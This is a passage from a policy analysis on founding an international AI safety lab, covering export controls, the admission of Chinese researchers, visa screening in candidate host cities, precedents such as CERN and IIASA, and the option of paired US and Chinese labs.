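American export regulations would cover less of the lab's non-American material if the lab left the United States. They apply to everything in the country, including a confidential file that a French developer such as Mistral has brought to San Francisco from Paris. They normally wouldn't cover that file in Paris, or most of what the lab's staff created there, if the staff kept American data out of their work. A lab in Paris could also use the exemptions for foreign employers.

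Locating the lab outside the United States does much less to ease access to American models and chips, which remain under American rules in every city. A foreign site may even be worse off if the US government reserves a model for American institutions. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron warned of the damage the United States would do if it could "turn off the switch" overnight, according to the National Law Review.

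The lab could protect part of its work by keeping copies of open models on its own computers. These models are now fairly close to the best closed ones. In July 2026, the American government's evaluators judged the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 comparable overall to an American model from about six months earlier. Interpretability research could continue on such models for a long time, but the lab could not test new systems before their release without the developer's cooperation and, for American systems, Washington's consent.

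## Admitting scientists from China and other rival states

Researchers who took their first degree in China made up nearly half the authors in a sample from a leading AI conference in 2022. To hire them, a lab would need a host country willing to admit them, and some of those still in China would also need Beijing's permission to leave.

Two kinds of scientist from rival states (strategic rivals of the host or of a leading member) raise different problems. A Chinese citizen who has lived in California for ten years and applies on her own mainly brings her skill. A scientist sent by a Beijing institute for two years also brings a connection to Chinese research, and then takes home whatever he has learned.

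### Where researchers trained in China work

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) uses a sample of 675 authors from the 2019 NeurIPS conference. Of these, 29% had earned their first degrees in China, 20% in the United States and 17% in Europe. Of the Chinese-trained authors, 56% worked or studied at American institutions and 37% at Chinese ones. By 2022, the Chinese-trained share had risen to nearly half, and the share of all authors working in China had risen from 11% to 28%. Chinese-trained researchers had therefore become more important to the field, while a smaller proportion of them were moving abroad.

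Most Chinese-trained researchers who had already moved to the United States stayed. The 2019 sample included 100 of them, and Sheehan and Zhuang found 87 still in the country in 2025. Only ten had left for China, but one was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models.

Many contributors to DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, did return to China. Johnston and Zegart, in *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, report that 70.3% of the contributors who had moved between countries ended up there. Thirteen had spent five or more years in the United States, and most of them went back, so time abroad doesn't guarantee that a scientist will stay. But these figures can't show how common returning is, because a list of people who worked on a Chinese company's models will naturally include many who returned to China.

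Interface finds that the Chinese-trained share of AI workers fell between April 2024 and September 2025 from 10.6% to 7.7% in the United States, from 15.3% to 10.8% in Singapore and from 6.2% to 4.5% in France. Each share fell by 27% to 29% of its starting value. If American hostility were the main cause, Singapore's share should have fallen proportionally less. The similarity suggests a common cause, such as better jobs in China or a change in how many Chinese-trained people keep public profiles, which are Interface's main source. The shares may also have fallen because other groups grew, and the Indian-trained share did grow in the United States.

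The lab could still recruit from the many Chinese researchers already settled abroad, but it would have more trouble finding the next generation there.

### How the six hosts screen researchers

President Trump's *Proclamation 10043* (2020) is the main American rule aimed at Chinese researchers. It bars Chinese graduate students and researchers from F (study) and J (exchange visit) visas if they have ties, including past study or employment, to an organisation that supports China's "military-civil fusion strategy", its policy of using civilian technology for military purposes. The proclamation has no end date. It exempts fields that wouldn't help the strategy and people the United States must admit under an international agreement.

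The rule has led to fewer refusals than its reputation suggests. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reports 1,964 refusals in fiscal year 2021, equal to about 2% of the visas issued to Chinese students. *Students hit out at US visa refusals* (Zhu, 2021), an article in the state-owned *China Daily*, reports that researchers at Georgetown University had estimated the rule could block 3,000 to 5,000 students a year. Sarah Spreitzer, who represents American universities in Washington, told The PIE News that officials said it affected less than 1% of graduate visa applicants. That figure probably covers applicants from every country. None of these figures includes people who never applied because they expected a refusal.

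More researchers may now be at risk of visa denial. In June 2026, the US Defense Department published a list of 188 "Chinese military companies" that includes Alibaba and Baidu, two of China's main AI developers. Chodorow Law Offices' *Department of Defense Blacklist Will Lead to F and J Visa Denials* predicts that visa officers will use the list to decide who has forbidden ties. If they do, someone who once had a summer job at Alibaba could be denied a visa for a research visit to Berkeley. Alibaba has sued to get off the list.

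Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) requires most foreigners to get a certificate before they do postgraduate study or research in sensitive subjects, including AI, but exempts citizens of the EU, the United States and several other partners. The Foreign Office checks each applicant's background and proposed work, which usually takes a month or more. It refused 1,104 people in 2022, up from 13 in 2016, but the scheme had expanded in that time to cover more subjects, and researchers as well as students. Researchers on Global Talent visas have generally not needed a certificate for their jobs, so the scheme is a bigger obstacle for newcomers than for senior scientists.

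Canada looks at current employers and funders. In January 2024, it published a list of 103 research organisations, 85 of them Chinese and the rest Iranian or Russian. A team working on sensitive technology can't get a federal research grant if any member has a current tie to one of them, though someone who has left a listed university is eligible. But visa officers can look further back. In December 2023, Canada's Federal Court upheld an officer's decision to refuse a visa to Yuekang Li, a Chinese engineer who had a PhD place at the University of Waterloo. The officer feared that China might pressure him to spy, partly because he had studied at Beihang University, which has close military links.

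The French government can declare part of a laboratory a restricted zone, and anyone who wants to work there, including a French citizen, then needs official approval. Switzerland has no equivalent national scheme for researchers, but in 2024 ETH Zurich began screening applicants from countries it considers risky, including China, by their nationality, previous university, funding and field. Singapore doesn't publish its screening criteria. In 2017 it expelled Huang Jing, a Chinese-born American professor it accused of working with a foreign government's intelligence agents.

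The table applies these rules to a Chinese doctoral student who has a master's degree from the Harbin Institute of Technology, which is on both American and Canadian lists, and who worked at Alibaba for two years. The last column covers the case where she joins the lab's staff under a headquarters agreement like those described earlier.

| City | As a visiting student for a year | As an employee of the lab |
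|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Probably refused under the proclamation | G-4 visa, which the proclamation doesn't cover |
| London | Needs an ATAS certificate | Exempt from immigration control, so no ATAS |
| Montreal | Possible refusal on security grounds | No work permit, but security checks |
| Paris | Needs approval if the lab is a restricted zone | The same |
| Zurich | Ordinary visa, plus ETH's checks if she enrols there | Legitimation card |
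| Singapore | No published test | Depends on the agreement |

A headquarters agreement would therefore remove most formal obstacles for staff, though every host would keep some power to refuse anyone it considered dangerous. Visiting students' admission would depend much more on the choice of city. The founders could reduce the difference by asking the host to treat visitors like staff, as France does at ITER.

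### China's limits on travel

Some of the scientists the lab might want can't leave China freely. In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had begun requiring some founders, researchers and executives at private AI companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad. The story, which The Straits Times reprinted as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, relies on unnamed sources, who could not say how many people the requirement affects. Officials reportedly choose people for their importance to the country, regardless of seniority. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) connects the policy with Manus, an AI company that moved from China to Singapore. In April, Beijing ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus and stopped the founders from leaving China.

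By late September, officials had told some people that their spouses and children also needed permission to travel, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). A researcher allowed to take a job in London might therefore be unable to bring his family. The article suggests that ambitious engineers may have to choose between staying in China and leaving earlier in their careers. A lab that wants Chinese recruits would do best to approach them as students, before they become important enough for officials to restrict their travel.

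New Chinese rules on exit bans took effect on 15 September. According to *China's new exit and entry regulation* (Zhou, 2026), ministries can now bar a citizen from leaving for breaking export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security. These bans have no fixed time limit, and officials don't have to notify the person if doing so might affect national security. Someone who harms China's security or interests while abroad can face a ban of six months to three years after returning.

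These rules could affect the lab's staff when they visit home, because China is also tightening control over its AI models. In October, it proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the draft covers the weights of some very large or highly ranked models, but exempts open-source technology and research already in the public domain. Until the final list takes effect, Chinese companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

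A Chinese employee of the lab could safely study a model that anyone can download. But if a former colleague told her how an unreleased Chinese model worked and she used that information in a test, officials might stop her from leaving China after a later visit home. The lab should warn its Chinese staff about this risk and never ask them for their former employers' secrets. China's rules are so new that it isn't yet clear how strictly officials will apply them.

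If China joined the lab, it could approve its own scientists' travel. But it would also choose which scientists came, and other members would wonder why it had chosen them.

### How other laboratories have handled rival states

CERN ended its cooperation with Russia on 30 November 2024 because of the war in Ukraine, affecting about 500 scientists who worked for Russian institutions. Russian citizens employed in other countries could continue, and some of the 500 stayed by finding a new employer. CERN also kept its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, an intergovernmental organisation near Moscow, so around 270 of the institute's scientists could stay. Ukraine objected because the institute is on Russian soil and Russia pays most of its budget.

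Most researchers at CERN work for a university or institute in their own country, so they were vulnerable when their governments fell out. An AI safety lab could protect Chinese scientists from a similar break by employing them directly. Direct employment would be little help to those who planned to go home, because a Chinese institute might not take them back after they had chosen to stay with the lab.

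ITER kept Russia as a full member. Its treaty has no procedure for expelling one, and the reactor needed Russian parts, including a ring-shaped magnet that reached France in early 2023. Russia is responsible for about 9% of the construction. The United States and China are also members, and their engineers work at the same site despite their governments' rivalry. ITER's members all share the technology they develop for it, but fusion is decades from commercial use, whereas leading AI models already have military and commercial value. An AI lab's treaty should let the members suspend a country's access to sensitive work without expelling it or dismissing its citizens.

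At SESAME, a research centre in Jordan that opened in 2017, scientists from Israel, Iran, Pakistan and the Palestinian territories share a powerful X-ray source. Its members include states that don't recognise each other. Users mostly bring their own samples for short visits and publish the results, so they don't need to trust one another with secrets. But taking part doesn't protect scientists from their countries' conflicts. Bombs in Tehran in 2010 killed two physicists who had represented Iran at SESAME, though nobody has shown that SESAME was the reason.

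All three laboratories did open science with large machines. They are good evidence that scientists from hostile states can work together on publishable research, but almost no evidence about whether such states would share secrets.

### What suspicion did to scientists in the United States

From 2018 to 2022, the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. It led to charges against more than two dozen academics, according to TIME. Many of the cases concerned undisclosed Chinese funding or jobs and involved no allegation of spying. Prosecutors dropped several of these cases, including the one against Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

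The fear spread well beyond the people charged. The sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues reported a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, in which 72% said they didn't feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. An advocacy group distributed the survey, so worried scientists may have been more likely to answer. Interface cites an estimate that departures of scientists of Chinese descent rose by 75% after the initiative began. The pandemic and China's recruitment probably account for some of the increase. If the 87 people in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who stayed are typical, top AI researchers were less likely to leave than scientists in general.

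Ruixue Jia and colleagues compared American life scientists who had collaborated with researchers in China to those who had collaborated with researchers in other countries. After the investigations began, the first group's new papers received relatively fewer citations. So suspicion can reduce research output even among scientists who stay and face no accusation. A lab that admitted Chinese researchers but searched their laptops at every border could lose much of the benefit of hiring them.

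### The case for admitting them

The simplest argument for admitting these scientists is that safety researchers are scarce. If the lab needed 200 technical staff, a rule against Chinese citizens would exclude many of the best candidates who don't already work on safety. But the rule would affect fewer people than the conference figures imply, because some authors who studied in China have since become American or Canadian citizens, and others would never leave Beijing.

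Another argument for admitting Chinese scientists is that Chinese companies now build models close to the best American ones, and a safety problem in one country's models may also appear in the other's. Scientists who know both could recognise it sooner. Opponents reply that Chinese developers publish many of their weights, so a lab of allies can study the models without hiring anyone from China. This works for finished models but not for failures during training that a company never announced. However, China's new rules may stop its scientists from describing those failures even if the lab hired them.

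The greatest potential benefit of admitting scientists from rival states is that their governments might be more willing to trust the lab's findings. If an American-led team announced that a Chinese model could help someone make a pathogen, Beijing might dismiss the result as propaganda. That would be harder if Chinese scientists had helped design the test, provided Beijing trusted them. It might regard a Chinese citizen who has spent fifteen years in California as one more American researcher. The benefit would therefore come mainly from scientists sent by Chinese institutions, who also pose the greater security risk.

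### The case against

Espionage happens at AI companies. In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and software engineer at Google, of stealing confidential files about its AI computing systems while secretly working with two companies in China. China's 2017 intelligence law also requires its citizens to assist the country's intelligence work. If a researcher did not want to help, officials could threaten her parents in China, so her personal loyalty is a poor guide to the risk.

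Nationality is a crude way to find the few people who would steal. Nobody knows what share of Chinese applicants intend to pass on secrets, but suppose for illustration that it is one in 500, and that a background check catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. Among 1,000 applicants, two would be spies. The check would flag one or two of them, along with about 50 innocent people. A ban would stop both spies but exclude 998 honest researchers. It also wouldn't stop a British or American employee from selling secrets, or outside hackers from stealing them.

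A supporter of the ban could answer that the harm from one theft of an unreleased model might outweigh the good 998 researchers could do. That depends on what a researcher can access. Ding could copy files because his job gave him access to them, but someone who studies published models has nothing comparable to steal.

Knowledge in people's heads is harder to contain. A researcher who spends two years testing American models may learn how a company got a new ability out of them, and could use that knowledge at a Chinese developer without copying a file. The lab would want its safety methods to spread this way, because a test for deception is more useful if Chinese companies run it too, but a researcher who learns those methods might also learn how to make models more capable.

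### An open tier and a restricted tier

Juijn and colleagues propose two security tiers for their European institution, based on five security levels from RAND, an American think tank. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 should stop criminal groups and dishonest insiders, and level 5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. The lower tier, at levels 1 and 2, would hold work that the institution can share, such as interpretability research. The upper tier, at levels 3 and 4, would hold dangerous models and defensive technology. Its staff would face occasional integrity tests and a programme to detect insider threats.

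New member countries would get into the lower tier easily. To use the upper tier, a government would have to meet strict cybersecurity standards and perhaps also conditions on the rule of law and freedoms. China would probably not meet the conditions on the rule of law and freedoms. Because all these conditions apply to governments, the lab would need separate rules for individuals. Without them, a Chinese citizen who had lived in Zurich since childhood might be treated the same as an official from Beijing.

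The split would also be awkward for a safety lab. Juijn and colleagues place their unit for assessing AI risks in the restricted upper tier and expect most other research to be open. Risk assessment would be a large part of a safety lab's work, so the restricted tier might contain the most important projects and a large share of the senior posts.

Second-class access would satisfy some researchers. A professor who wants to publish and has never had access to an unreleased model would lose nothing by joining the open tier, and would gain computing power and colleagues. An ambitious engineer would be less happy if she could never lead the team that tests the newest systems. She could earn more at a company, and many American companies already employ Chinese citizens in senior research jobs, so the lab could train her and then lose her to one of them.

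Beijing has less reason to accept an arrangement that lets Chinese scientists see only what the lab is going to publish, because China could read the papers without paying a membership fee. Mutual restrictions would be easier to defend. American staff would have no right to see unreleased Chinese weights either, and each country could let a small approved team test its own models with jointly designed methods. China might then join to have a say in setting the tests, but the other members would have to accept that they could not fully check the results.

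Governments that worry about espionage may also reject the arrangement, because people in the two tiers would still mix, for example at lunch. Separate buildings would reduce leaks but also prevent some useful contact, as happened when the laboratories at Jussieu moved apart. The restricted teams would need their own entrance, network and meeting rooms, while the open teams could work much like a university department.

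The companies would make the final decision on much of this. OpenAI already approves each outside evaluator who works on its premises, so the lab couldn't promise its own staff equal access even if every member government agreed to it. A Chinese or French citizen might get access to one company's model and be refused another's. The lab could promise to base its own decisions on the individual person and project, with written reasons and a right of appeal.

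Open-tier researchers could still take part in some restricted work. A scientist without clearance could develop a test using a published model and give it to a cleared colleague, who would run it on the unreleased one and return a score. The company would have to agree to release the score, and the scientist couldn't look inside the model to see why it failed. The lab could also normally open restricted results to all its staff after a set date, such as the model's public release. Most models go on sale within months, so for many projects the wait would be short.

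## Host cities that both the United States and China could accept

American and Chinese engineers work together at ITER, a fusion project in southern France that both governments help fund. France belongs to NATO, so a host doesn't have to be neutral in the usual sense for both powers to accept it. The word "neutral" has at least four different meanings, and a country can be neutral in one sense but not the others.

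### Four meanings of neutrality

A state that is permanently neutral under international law promises to stay out of other countries' wars and not to let either side use its territory. The European powers recognised Switzerland's neutrality in 1815, and Austria wrote its neutrality into constitutional law in 1955. These duties concern war, so a neutral state can still impose economic sanctions or refuse visas.

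Freedom from alliances means having no treaty duty to defend another country. Singapore has no such duty, although American warships use its naval base. Equal access means people, money and equipment from the United States and China can enter on the same terms. A reputation for fair hosting comes from years of hosting rival delegations without favouring any of them.

| Host | Legal neutrality | Outside military alliances | Equal access for Americans and Chinese | Record as a host |
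|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Yes | Yes | Partial | Strong |
| Austria | Yes | Yes | Partial | Strong |
| Singapore | No | Yes | Partial | Good |
| France | No | No | Partial | Good |
| Britain | No | No | Weak | Good |
| Canada | No | No | Weak | Mixed |
| United States | No | No | Weak | Mixed |

The last two columns are rough judgements. Britain scores badly on access because its security check for researchers exempts Americans but not Chinese citizens. Canada has a similar problem because most of the institutions on its research blacklist are Chinese. No host gets a perfect score, because American export rules apply to American chips and models everywhere.

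Geneva hosts the United Nations' European headquarters, Vienna hosts the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Singapore hosts the secretariat of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), to which both the United States and China belong. Montreal hosts the UN's aviation agency, but Canada lost Beijing's trust in 2018, when police in Vancouver arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of Huawei, at Washington's request. China detained two Canadians within days and released them only when she went home in 2021. Switzerland, Austria and Singapore also have extradition treaties with the United States, so China would probably want the headquarters agreement to limit such arrests.

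China would want a host country able to refuse American demands, while the United States would want one able to catch spies, because the lab's most valuable secrets would probably be American. Austria is weak on counterespionage, since its law has traditionally punished spying only when it was directed against Austria.

### The institute near Vienna

The closest precedent is the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), which the United States and the Soviet Union helped to found during the Cold War. President Lyndon Johnson began the project in 1966 and sent McGeorge Bundy, his former national security adviser, to discuss it with the Soviet government. Bundy dealt with Jermen Gvishiani, a senior science official and the Soviet premier's son-in-law. Scientific organisations from twelve countries signed the charter in London in October 1972.

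The members were mostly academies of science rather than governments. This let East Germans take part at a time when the United States did not recognise their state. The American decision theorist Howard Raiffa became the first director, and Gvishiani chaired the council. The two superpowers paid equal shares, larger than any other member's.

France offered a site at Fontainebleau, but Austria won by offering a former Habsburg palace at Laxenburg, just south of Vienna, which it restored and let to the institute for a nominal rent. Both superpowers had already accepted Austria's neutrality. They had occupied the country, along with Britain and France, until 1955, and its promise to stay neutral had persuaded the Soviet Union to leave. Vienna was also close to the Soviet bloc, and American and Soviet officials had worked there at the International Atomic Energy Agency since 1957.

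The institute avoided weapons and chose problems that crossed borders or that every industrial country had, such as energy, water and food. In the 1980s its researchers built a computer model of acid rain that estimated how much a cut in one country's sulphur emissions would help its neighbours. European governments used the model to negotiate a 1994 agreement on sulphur. They had to trust its figures because these affected how much each country would have to spend. A safety lab would want governments to trust its tests in the same way.

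The Reagan administration stopped paying for American membership in the institute because officials wanted to save money and feared that the institute was helping Moscow collect Western technology. The US National Academy of Sciences left at the end of 1982, and Britain's Royal Society left too. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences then took over the American membership and maintained it with private money until relations improved.

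Austria did not cause the American withdrawal from IIASA and could not prevent it. Choosing a neutral host protects a lab from disputes involving the host country, but a member that no longer wants to share research with a rival can leave wherever the lab is. IIASA survived because other members kept paying and a private body could take the American seat. A safety lab could follow this model by limiting any one member's share of the budget and letting scientific academies join if their governments leave. China joined IIASA in 2002, so the model has also worked for today's rivals.

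Hosting a joint institute in Laxenburg, Austria, has worked for research that members could publish. The institute did not ask the Pentagon for missile designs, whereas a safety lab would ask American companies for unreleased models. The talks to set up the institute also took six years, and the leading AI models now change several times a year.

### A Swiss hub for AI research

Sophie-Charlotte Fischer and Andreas Wenger of ETH Zurich made the case for Switzerland in *A Politically Neutral Hub for AI Research*, an article that Diplomatic Courier republished in June 2019. They argued that a few large companies and competing governments were gaining too much control over AI. Their hub would do basic research across several disciplines, and it would have four functions:

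- offer leading AI researchers an attractive place to work
- study technical and social risks and ways to manage them
- help to develop norms and best practices
- train researchers

They thought Switzerland would be a credible host because it was politically neutral, stable and self-reliant, and had experience bringing governments, companies and other groups together. It also had strong technical universities and offices of large technology companies.

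This is close to the open part of a safety lab, and little of it is out of date. But the article does not cover how the hub would get access to companies' best models, which matters more now than it did in 2019. Calling a lab "neutral" does not give it that access. Lab42, a donor-funded laboratory in Davos, opened in 2022 to offer an alternative to American and Chinese AI. According to Swissinfo's *A 'neutral' hub for artificial intelligence in the Swiss Alps*, it employed about a dozen researchers and had no government members apart from local and cantonal donors.

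Switzerland's sanctions on Russia are the usual objection. It adopted the European Union's measures within days of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and Moscow put it on a list of unfriendly states. The sanctions were compatible with legal neutrality, but they showed that the status does not keep Switzerland out of economic conflict. (CERN's later break with Russian institutes was a decision by its member states, not by the Swiss.)

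China would have to consider what Switzerland might do in a war over Taiwan. If Switzerland joined sanctions against China, Swiss banks might have to freeze Beijing's contributions to the lab and perhaps some salaries. The headquarters agreement could exempt both. So far, Switzerland has been more cautious towards China than towards Russia. It has had a free-trade agreement with China since 2014, and it did not adopt the EU's 2021 sanctions on Chinese officials over abuses in Xinjiang.

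Dependence on American chips is harder to fix through a treaty with Switzerland. Switzerland can currently import the chips without a licence, but the United States left it out of the most favoured group in a 2025 rule that it later abandoned, and could do so again. Switching to Chinese chips would also be difficult, because the US Commerce Department warned in 2025 that using Huawei's advanced AI chips anywhere might break American rules. Fischer told Swissinfo that she still considered Switzerland a credible host, partly because it is outside the EU, but that cooperation on AI had become harder, and she pointed to the American chip controls.

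A better argument for Switzerland is that its institutions work. Its officials know how to admit a delegation that another delegation hates, and the country has a law for international organisations. Albert Rösti, a member of the Swiss cabinet, makes this argument in NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). He calls Geneva "the natural home" for work on AI governance because so many international organisations, scientific institutions and diplomats are there.

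That argument supports Geneva more than Zurich, where the AI researchers are. The cities are less than three hours apart by train, so the lab could put its researchers in Zurich and hold council meetings in Geneva. Austria could make the same claim for Vienna, but the city has far fewer AI companies than Zurich, and Austria, as an EU member, has to apply any sanctions the EU adopts.

### Singapore between the two powers

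There is better evidence that American and Chinese AI scientists will cooperate in Singapore than in Switzerland. In 2025 more than 100 researchers, including people from leading American companies and Chinese universities, contributed to the Singapore Consensus, a list of shared priorities for AI safety research. Many had come to the city anyway for a machine-learning conference. Agreeing on a list takes much less trust than running a lab together, but the list could serve as the lab's first research agenda.

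Like Switzerland, Singapore imposed sanctions on Russia in 2022. Its bigger problem is that in 2026 China and the United States both acted to stop companies from using Singapore to get around national controls. China ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus even though Manus had moved to Singapore, and the United States began to require licences for advanced chips sent there.

Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that computing rented abroad in places such as Singapore could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026. Singapore was reviewing the U.S. rule on AI export controls the day after its release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

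Neither government was targeting public research, and Washington could exempt a lab it had joined. But the dispute weakens the idea that both governments will trust a host because it does business with both. Singapore's open economy gives each government reason to suspect that the other is using Singapore. Switzerland attracts less of this suspicion, mainly because fewer Chinese AI companies operate there.

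### What the two governments have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Officials held the first round in September, during trade talks in the United States (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). The Biden administration had already met Chinese officials in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024.

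At a summit in Washington later in September, the United States and China agreed to meet again by November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government calls them an "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two sides had still agreed to the incident channel only in principle, and that its scope was unclear. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement released after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders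 agree on human control of military SI*. Trump also rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI at the summit.

UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gave 27 November as the date of the next round of US-China AI talks. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first round. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department's export bureau attributes both the writing and the direction of the new chip controls to the National Security Council and the Treasury, which Bessent heads. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably wonder whether information shared in the talks would help the United States design its next set of controls.

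Neither government appears to have said publicly that it would join a shared lab in any city. The closest American statement is in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, where Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. 24 Chasa's *Доналд Тръмп*, a Bulgarian article on the Shenzhen meeting, reports that Trump called for wider cooperation on AI, farm products and energy. It gives no details of what that cooperation would involve.

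In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggested three subjects for the US-China AI dialogue in November: a common scale of risks, rules on which incidents to report and how fast, and a wider framework that gives more countries a voice. A common scale would be useful to a lab, but creating one doesn't require a lab.

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the September results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

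### The Shanghai organisation and the Geneva summit

China has meanwhile founded its own international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. It proposed the organisation in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai a year later (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). The organisation will be an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in the city. Its founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan. Arab 48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) adds Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and counts ten African and twelve Asian members. Neither source names any of the candidate hosts as a member, though Arab 48 does not identify all the Asian members.

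EIN Presswire's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists the organisation's aims as international cooperation and governance, so it isn't a laboratory yet. It could still make a shared lab harder to found, because the Chinese government now has a headquarters of its own to promote and would probably ask why the lab should not be in Shanghai. American companies would be very unlikely to send unreleased models there.

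Switzerland will host the next global AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss delegate is Fabiola Gianotti, who directed CERN from 2016 to 2025. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* puts the cost at about CHF 6 million. Federal Councillor Albert Rösti acknowledged in September that the budget was rather small but expected the summit to succeed, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). CHF 6 million would cover less than a quarter of one year's wages for a 200-person lab in Zurich on the UN pay system.

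The published plans cover innovation, trust and better processes for international discussion, but don't mention a lab. Still, few people know better than Gianotti how such an institution works. The founding governments could also use the summit as a deadline for agreeing on rules for a competition to host the lab.

### Paired labs

The two powers could instead each run a lab at home and have the labs work together. American and Soviet scientists did something similar in 1988, when neither side trusted the other's way of measuring underground nuclear explosions. Soviet scientists took their instruments to a test in Nevada in August, and Americans took theirs to one in Kazakhstan in September. Comparing the measurements helped the two governments agree in 1990 on how to verify a treaty limiting such tests, which they had signed in 1974.

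Paired AI labs could start with a model that anyone can download. Suppose they design a test of 100 tasks and both run it on that model. If one lab records 40 successes and the other 42, the difference is well within chance. If the second records 15, they have probably set up the test differently and can compare their code to find out how. Once their results agree, each lab would run the test on its own country's unreleased models and share the scores.

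Having staff work from existing institutions in their own countries would avoid most of the obstacles to a shared site. Chinese scientists would not need permission to spend years abroad, and American companies would not have to show their model weights to foreigners. Paul Triolo, a China specialist quoted by VOA, expects the incident channel between the two countries to need technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions. The same people could begin the joint tests.

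With paired labs, neither side could check the other's scores on closed models. A lab might report only the flattering results, or a company might train its model to pass. In 1988 the visitors brought their own instruments and stood near the explosion. The AI equivalent would be letting two or three foreign scientists watch a test without access to the weights, but even that may be more than either government would allow at first. Paired labs can also lose political support. American and Chinese nuclear laboratories worked together on arms control in the 1990s, until accusations of Chinese espionage ended the programme.

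Paired labs would also give up much of the benefit of sharing a building. Laboratories at Jussieu became far more likely to publish together once they shared a building, and researchers in Beijing and San Francisco would rarely meet by accident. A shared lab would be better for joint research over many years if both countries would join it, but a pair is much easier to start for comparing tests, which is the only part of this work that either government has come close to endorsing.

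If Washington agreed, an allied lab in London or Paris could take the place of an American one and work with a lab in Beijing or Shanghai. The allied lab's founders could then choose their city without asking China to approve it. The two teams would still need somewhere to meet for a week or two at a time, but that place would be much easier to choose. In 2025 alone, American and Chinese trade negotiators met in Geneva, London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur.
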